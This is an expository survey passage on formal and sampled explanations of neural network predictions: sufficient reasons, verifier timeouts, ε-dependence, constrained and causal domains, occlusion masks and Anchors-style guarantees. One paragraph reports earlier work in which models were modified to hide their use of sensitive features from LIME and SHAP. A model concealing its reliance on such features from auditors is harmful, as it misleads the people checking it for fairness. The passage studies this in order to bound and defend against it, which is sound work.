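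However, a sum of single-feature functions can't represent a switch like the one in the example network, where a decides whether b or c counts. That network is a sum of two parts with two features each, ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(c − a). Refaeli and colleagues prove that for sums of this kind, finding a smallest reason is Σ2-hard again, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per part.

They propose two ways around this. One is to require a stronger form of sufficiency, which must hold even when the free features take different values in different parts. At (1, 1, 1, 0), {b, c} is sufficient because the score is a + (1 − a) = 1. But if the first part uses a = 0 and the second uses a = 1, both parts are 0, so {b, c} fails the stronger test, while {a, b} passes. The stronger test deliberately allows such inconsistent values, which are a familiar source of error in interval arithmetic.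 Every set that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, and the verifier can analyse each part separately.

The other way is to merge parts that share a feature. In the example, {a, b} and {a, c} become the group {a, b, c}, and d stays outside it. The algorithm bounds the worst loss for every subset of every group and picks the best combination, which gives a smallest reason in the ordinary sense. A group of s features has 2^s subsets, so this works only if the groups stay small.

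Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine tabular datasets with ε = 0.1 and at most two features per part. With small groups, they found smaller reasons on average than the deletion algorithm did on all nine datasets, and found them faster on seven. On the German credit data, a reason contained 31% of the features and took 216 seconds to find, compared with 66% and 3,064 seconds for deletion in a fixed order. A smallest reason can't be larger than any other, so only the size of the gap is informative. Part of the gap may come from unfinished runs, because several average times for deletion in the experiments with the stronger test are within a minute of one hour, which suggests a time limit.

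The stronger test does not guarantee this advantage. On the Compas data, it kept 51% of the features, while deletion in a better order kept 40%.

On bike-sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with two features per part to 93.0% with four, but the search became much harder.

### What a timeout means

A complete verifier would eventually resolve every query, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU it has to split, so in practice users set a time limit. If the verifier reaches that limit, it has neither a proof nor a counterexample, and whether the feature matters remains unknown.

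The deletion algorithm, including the version in VeriX+, treats a timeout like a counterexample and fixes the feature again. The final set still guarantees the label, because features are left free only when there is a proof that changing them can't change the label. But some features may be fixed only because time ran out, and a faster computer could return a smaller set. If the fixed pixels of an image are marked, a viewer can trust that the unmarked pixels don't matter while the marked ones stay fixed. Showing that every marked pixel is needed requires a counterexample for each one.

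De Palma and colleagues propose to let unresolved features keep varying in later queries. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts the features into three groups:

- Invariants are features that the verifier has proved free, as a group, while all others stay fixed.
- Unknowns are features whose queries remained unresolved.
- Counterfactuals are features that produce a counterexample when they vary together with the invariants and the unknowns.

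Their example is a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data, with ε = 0.6. They go through the features in order under both rules:

| Feature | Unresolved features fixed | Unresolved features varying |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | proved free | proved free |
| x6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| x7 | timeout | timeout |
| x8 | proved free | counterexample |
| x9 | timeout | counterexample |

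The two results for x8 are consistent because it can vary together with x1 to x5 while x7 is fixed, but not when x7 varies too. A counterfactual in FaVeX may therefore not be relevant in the sense of belonging to a minimal reason, because its counterexample may depend on an unknown that a user willing to wait longer would have fixed.

The example also violates the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to extend the invariants by any single feature. Here the verifier had already proved that x8 could be added to x1 through x5. A final pass that retests the counterfactuals with the unknowns fixed would correct this and could enlarge the certified set.

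Letting the unknowns vary makes counterexamples easier to find in practice, because there is a larger space to search. De Palma and colleagues show this on a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Their results are averages over only three images per dataset.

| Data | Unresolved pixels | Pixels not proved free | With counterexample | Unresolved | Time per image |
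|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.25 | fixed | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| MNIST, ε = 0.25 | varying | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | fixed | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | varying | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

Under the usual rule, the verifier found no counterexamples in hours of computation, so the 452 highlighted pixels are only those for which it failed to find a proof. When the unknowns are allowed to vary, nearly half of the highlighted pixels on MNIST have a counterexample. The certified part hardly changes, with about 330 of 784 pixels free in both cases.

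FaVeX also saves time by reusing earlier work. It starts the search for each new counterexample from the point that came closest to being one in the previous query, and changes only the newly freed feature. It also reuses the verifier's ReLU splits from the previous query. On a network with 100 ReLUs, the two kinds of reuse cut the average time for a CIFAR-10 image from 198 seconds with batches alone to 25 seconds, with reasons of the same size. Reusing splits did not help on the large networks.

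Testing pixels in batches can even take longer than testing them one at a time when most of the pixels stay in the reason. On the MNIST images with the 230,000-ReLU network, batches took 9,165 seconds, compared with 7,980 for single pixels. FaVeX starts with batches but switches permanently to single pixels after the first single pixel fails, and it took 4,447 seconds.

### Model sizes out of reach

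According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier tools could compute minimal reasons for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, one can compute sufficient reasons, but these may contain superfluous features. The network with 230,000 ReLUs is near the upper end of what De Palma and colleagues could handle, and its developers had trained it to make proofs easier. An ordinary network of the same size would probably leave more pixels unresolved. Proofs of unconditional irrelevance have been limited to smaller networks. Those that Khedr and Shoukry certified for fairness had 40 to 60 hidden units.

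All the FaVeX results are for ReLU networks without attention. De Palma and colleagues expect that other architectures will need better verifiers. Attention is hard to bound linearly because a token affects both the attention weights and the values, which the head multiplies together. The softmax also needs its own approximation.

Certificates exist for transformers, however. Wu and colleagues report using VeriX+ on a transformer that processes pictures from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft. In the example they show, the transformer's reason is more compact than that of a fully connected network for the same picture. They also apply their method to sentiment analysis of text.

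A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is almost sixty times the size of the largest network in the FaVeX experiments, and it uses attention in every layer. For such a model, the only proofs that remain practical are those that follow from its architecture, such as the one a causal mask provides.

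## Which completions count: small changes, realistic inputs and probabilities

Most proofs for larger networks let each feature change only by a small amount ε. For traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Such a proof covers only changes within its limit, and a different ε can change which features matter for the same network and input.

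For the example network at (1, 1, 0, 0), the second unit stays off as long as ε is below 1/2, and lowering both a and b by ε gives the lowest possible score, 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2 this is 0.6, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. At ε = 0.25 the score can fall to 1/2, which is no longer above the threshold. A sufficient reason must then fix a or b, and fixing either one is enough because it keeps the score at 1 − ε or more.

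| Largest allowed change ε | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| below 0.25 | the empty set |
| from 0.25 to just below 0.5 | {a}, {b} |
| from 0.5 to 1 | {a, b} |

So b is redundant at ε = 0.2, one of two alternatives at 0.3, and necessary at 1. An empty reason proves that the prediction is robust to small changes, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at the label. A shorter reason in one paper doesn't show that its network relies on fewer pixels than another paper's network, unless both used the same ε.

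### Painting over a free region

A certificate for small changes does not show that someone could paint over the free pixels without changing the prediction, although an image with those pixels greyed out suggests this. With 256 brightness levels, ε = 0.01 allows a pixel to change by two levels, whereas painting it black can change it by 255. In the example network, all four features are free at ε = 0.2, yet setting a or b to 0 changes the label.

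A verifier can check the painting claim directly if the domain has a different range for each region. For example, suppose c and d can take any value from 0 to 1, while a and b move by at most 0.2. The first unit then outputs at least 0.6 and the second can only add to that. This proves that the label stays 1 when c and d are painted over, even with some noise in a and b.

Attribution scores based on verified bounds also depend on ε. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues) presents EVA, a method that computes how far a rival class's score could rise above the predicted class's score when all features vary by up to ε. EVA then repeats the calculation with one group of features fixed. The group's attribution score is how much the result drops.

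In the example network, the corresponding quantity is 1/2 minus the lowest possible score. At ε = 0.2 it is −0.1 when everything varies and −0.3 when a is fixed, so EVA assigns 0.2 to a, although no change this small can alter the label. At ε = 1 the quantity is 1/2, and it stays there if only a or only b is fixed, because lowering the other still brings the score to 0. EVA therefore assigns zero to each feature by itself and a positive value only to the pair {a, b}, although a and b are both necessary. On large networks, EVA also subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference is not a bound on the true drop.

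### Completions that the model will never meet

Letting every pixel take any value avoids the problem with painting, but most completions then look like static. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Suppose a set of pixels guarantees the label 0 among all images of these two digits. If the remaining pixels may also show part of a cat, some completion may get the label 1, and the set is then no longer sufficient. The explanation has to include more pixels, only to rule out images that nobody will give to the classifier.

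*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations (2021)* argues that a network's response to such completions depends largely on influences other than its training data, such as the settings used in training. The network cannot have learned from the data how to respond to kinds of input the data did not contain. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, so the paper calls explanations based on such inputs "socially misaligned".

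Amir and colleagues restrict the completions with an indicator π, which is 1 for inputs that count and 0 for all others. A set S is then sufficient if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z with π(x_S; z_rest) = 1.

### Constraints that someone can write down

Sometimes the realistic inputs follow known rules. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, describe a company that decides whether to interview graduates based on which of four courses they took: Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence. The university requires every student to take Probability or Logic. Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic. Only nine of the sixteen combinations of courses obey these rules.

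One student took Logic and Knowledge Representation, and the classifier grants an interview. If all sixteen course combinations count, the only minimal reason for this decision is that the student took both courses. Under the university's rules, Knowledge Representation alone is enough. The classifier rejects only two combinations that include it, and no student can have either one because they contain neither Probability nor Logic.

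Constraints never make reasons longer, because removing completions cannot break a guarantee, but they can make reasons much shorter. For example, if feature 1 can be 1 only when all the others are 1 too, a reason with n features can shrink to feature 1 alone. To apply a constraint, a verifier accepts only counterexamples that satisfy it. Gorji and Rubin show that, for a positive decision, this is equivalent to changing the classifier to give every forbidden input a positive label. Giving forbidden inputs a negative label would produce the longest reasons, because every forbidden completion would become a counterexample.

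The shorter reasons are easy to misread, because the classifier may rely heavily on a feature they leave free. In the interview example, Logic is free once Knowledge Representation is fixed, but a student who drops Logic must have taken Artificial Intelligence and Probability instead, and the classifier may still rely heavily on the Logic column. A feature can even be free because the constraint prevents it from varying. Suppose the allowed domain consisted of a million existing photographs. Three pixels with 256 levels each have almost 17 million combinations, so three well-chosen pixels could identify one photograph. They would then be a sufficient reason for its label, whatever the network computes. Constraints can also give a network several minimal global sufficient reasons, as the one-hot columns showed.

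### Learned domains and people who ignore them

Nobody has a complete list of rules for what counts as a photograph of a traffic sign, so researchers commonly train a second model to recognise inputs that resemble the data. It may be a generative model, which approximates the probability of each possible image. Amir and colleagues note that modelling realistic inputs is often harder than the original classification task. An algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time for a decision tree that classifies 0s and 1s, but finding one becomes NP-hard when completions are restricted by a sufficiently expressive detector of realistic inputs.

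The quality of the certificate then depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector accepts static, the reason may be longer than necessary, but its guarantee still holds for real images. If the detector rejects a realistic image that would get a different label, the verifier misses a counterexample, and the certificate is wrong about inputs that the network will receive.

Someone attacking a classifier doesn't have to use realistic inputs. Putting tape on a traffic sign, for example, may produce an image unlike any in the training data. A claim about security therefore needs a domain that includes every input an attacker could produce, while the domain for a claim about routine use can be narrower.

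Unrealistic completions also help dishonest developers. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe earlier work that modified models to hide their use of sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Such a model can use the sensitive feature on real people's data but ignore it on the odd mixtures of values that an attribution method generates. Lin and colleagues bound how much this can change a model's average output over the completions. If two models agree on all realistic inputs, their outputs lie between −B and B, and a share Q of the completions is realistic, then their averages differ by at most 2B(1 − Q). When few completions are realistic, agreement on realistic inputs hardly limits this difference.

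Filling in the missing features only with realistic values can expose the hidden feature, but the estimation is more complex and error-prone. This trick doesn't work against a proof over all completions, because the domain includes the realistic inputs. If the network uses a sensitive feature on those inputs, a set that omits the feature will fail. Unlike an average, a proof that a set suffices over a large domain also holds for every smaller domain that contains the input.

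### Inputs that cause one another

Constraints specify which combinations can occur, but not what else changes when one feature does. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, add this information with a structural causal model. It has an equation for each feature, which computes the feature from its causes and from background factors. They then look for actual causes as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define them. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if it passes two tests:

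- Changing the features in the set, and letting the effects on other features follow, changes the prediction. One may also hold some of the other features at their actual values, and these form the contingency.
- No smaller part of the set passes the first test.

This is a causal counterpart of a minimal contrastive reason. In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5. The applicant has high expenses, negative cash flow and no unsecured exposure. Setting expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the label. Removing the negative cash flow alone does not change the label, because under the equations this applicant then has unsecured exposure. Removing it while holding exposure at its actual value does change the label, so negative cash flow is also a cause.

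Strobel and colleagues also explained a network that flags households in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, for checks on their benefits. They based the causal model on the programme's regulations and studied only eleven predictions. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the causal model. On synthetic data, assuming independence recovered just 33% of the true minimal causes, and 74.3% of the sets returned were valid but not minimal.

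The definition explains why so many sets failed on minimality. Holding every other feature at its actual value is always a permitted contingency, so any set that changes the prediction when the inputs are independent also passes the first test in the causal model. It can fail only because fewer changes are enough once their effects on other features are included.

Contingencies can also bring back unrealistic inputs. For this loan applicant, the equations would never produce a positive cash flow without unsecured exposure, yet negative cash flow counts as a cause because of this combination. The causal model therefore shortens the list of causes but still allows tests on inputs that could not occur. The results also depend on the causal model being right. Strobel and colleagues assume that it is, an assumption more plausible for a benefits programme with written rules than for the pixels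 of an image.

### Occlusion tests one fill at a time

Many heat maps come from testing one completion or a few. Occlusion covers one region at a time with a fixed colour and records how much the score falls. At (1, 1, 0, 0), covering a or b with 0 changes the label, and covering c or d with 0 changes nothing. If the fill is 1, a and b keep their values and no feature appears to matter. Fel and colleagues note that covering a grey pixel in an image with a grey mask likewise has no effect.

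Mask optimisation searches for a small visible region that preserves the prediction. SEAMS, a method presented in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), uses a mask that gives each pixel a visibility between 0 and 1. During the search, it replaces the hidden parts with a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a heavily distorted one. It adjusts the mask by gradient descent to keep the network's output close to the original while leaving little of the image visible.

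They then tested finished masks with two fills. The masks for ten images kept about 1.7% of each image on average. The table shows the probability the network gave the original class.

| Image | Hidden pixels grey | Hidden pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten images | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

Both columns show the same visible pixels. For the coucal, these pixels fully preserve the prediction when the rest of the image is blurred, but not when it is grey. A blurred background still shows the colours and rough layout of the scene, so the network may use the area that the mask marks as unnecessary. Trędowicz and colleagues accept this, and describe their masks as sufficient only together with the fill used to find them.

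A high probability can even come mostly from the fill. Another test kept 10% of the pixels and estimated the others from their neighbours, with some added noise. The network gave the original class an average probability of 58.8% with the pixels that SEAMS chose, 51.6% with pixels scattered at random, and only 28.3% with those that integrated gradients chose. Random pixels do so well because they are spread over the whole picture, so the fill can reconstruct much of it. A high probability in this test is therefore weak evidence that the network needs the chosen pixels.

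The shape of the hidden area can also carry information. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed 70% of the pixels from small photographs and retrained a network on what remained. They removed a central circle in one version, and the centre plus a small area at the edge in the other. The position of the edge area depended on the class. The network retrained on the second version learned to predict the class from the position of this gap and reached an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.60 or 0.66 in the first version (the paper gives both figures).

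### The share of completions that keep the label

With b fixed at 1 and the other three features filled with 0, the example network's label changes to 0. If the fill is 1, the label stays 1. Counting all eight completions gives a fuller picture. Bassan and colleagues define the share of completions that keep the label as

share(S) = (completions of x_S with label f(x)) / (all completions of x_S).

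This is the probability that the label stays the same if each free feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1, 0, 0), where the label is 1, it equals the average v(S) from the Shapley calculation, which was 3/4 for {b} and 1 for {a, b}.

The share also depends on the domain. In the interview example, Knowledge Representation alone keeps the positive decision in six of eight completions, which is again 3/4. Among the four completions that the university's rules allow, the share is 1.

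In 2021, Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues introduced the term "δ-relevant" for a set whose share is at least δ. For δ = 3/4, {b} qualifies and is half the size of the sufficient reason {a, b}. Using small δ-relevant sets addresses the complaint that a few strange completions can make an explanation very long.

But they are harder to minimise, because fixing another feature can lower the share. Fixing c at 0 as well as b reduces it from 3/4 to 1/2, since a then decides the label alone. As a result, the deletion algorithm can return a larger set than necessary. With δ = 3/4 and the order a, b, c, d, it first tries to free a while b, c and d are fixed. The share is only 1/2, so it keeps a and never reconsiders it. It also keeps b, then frees c and d, and returns {a, b}, although {b} would have been enough.

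### Guarantees from samples

Counting completions exactly is infeasible for most networks, so practical methods use random samples to estimate the share that keep the prediction. The best-known example is Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed in 2018. An anchor is a rule such as "b = 1". Its precision is the probability that a random input that satisfies the rule gets the same label as the input being explained. The method looks for a rule whose precision is, with high confidence, at least some threshold, such as 0.95.

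The guarantee contains two probabilities. The precision of 0.95 allows one in twenty inputs covered by the rule to get another label. The confidence is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that a rule reaches this precision. If the confidence is 95% and someone explains a thousand predictions, up to about fifty of the rules may fall short.

Sampling has a great advantage over proof in cost. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated share is within η of the true one with confidence 1 − β if the number of independent samples is at least

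ln(2/β) / (2η²).

To estimate a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough, however many features the input has. If the search compares a thousand candidate rules, each needs about 2,120 samples for all the estimates to be within 0.05 at once with the same confidence. The method only has to run the model, so it also works for models far too large for a verifier.

Sampled stability guarantees apply the same idea to heat maps. The test keeps the highest-scoring features visible, reveals up to r of the others at random, and estimates how often the predicted label stays the same. The features still hidden are usually set to a fixed value, so the guarantee does not cover other values they could take.

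Like Shapley values, all these guarantees depend on the distribution that generates the samples. In the example network, {b} fails only when a and c are both 0. If a is 0 in one case out of a thousand and c is 0 half the time, independently, the share for {b} is 0.9995, so an explanation that lists only b looks almost perfect. If the network is later used on a population in which a is always 0, the share falls to 1/2, though the proof for {a, b} still holds.

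Random sampling can miss rare counterexamples even when the sample is large. If a thousand random completions all keep the label, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of completions change it. But suppose twenty 0/1 features are free and exactly one of their 1,048,576 combinations changes the label. A million random samples have about a 39% chance of missing that combination. An attacker who can choose the input may still find it with a gradient or by inspecting the weights.
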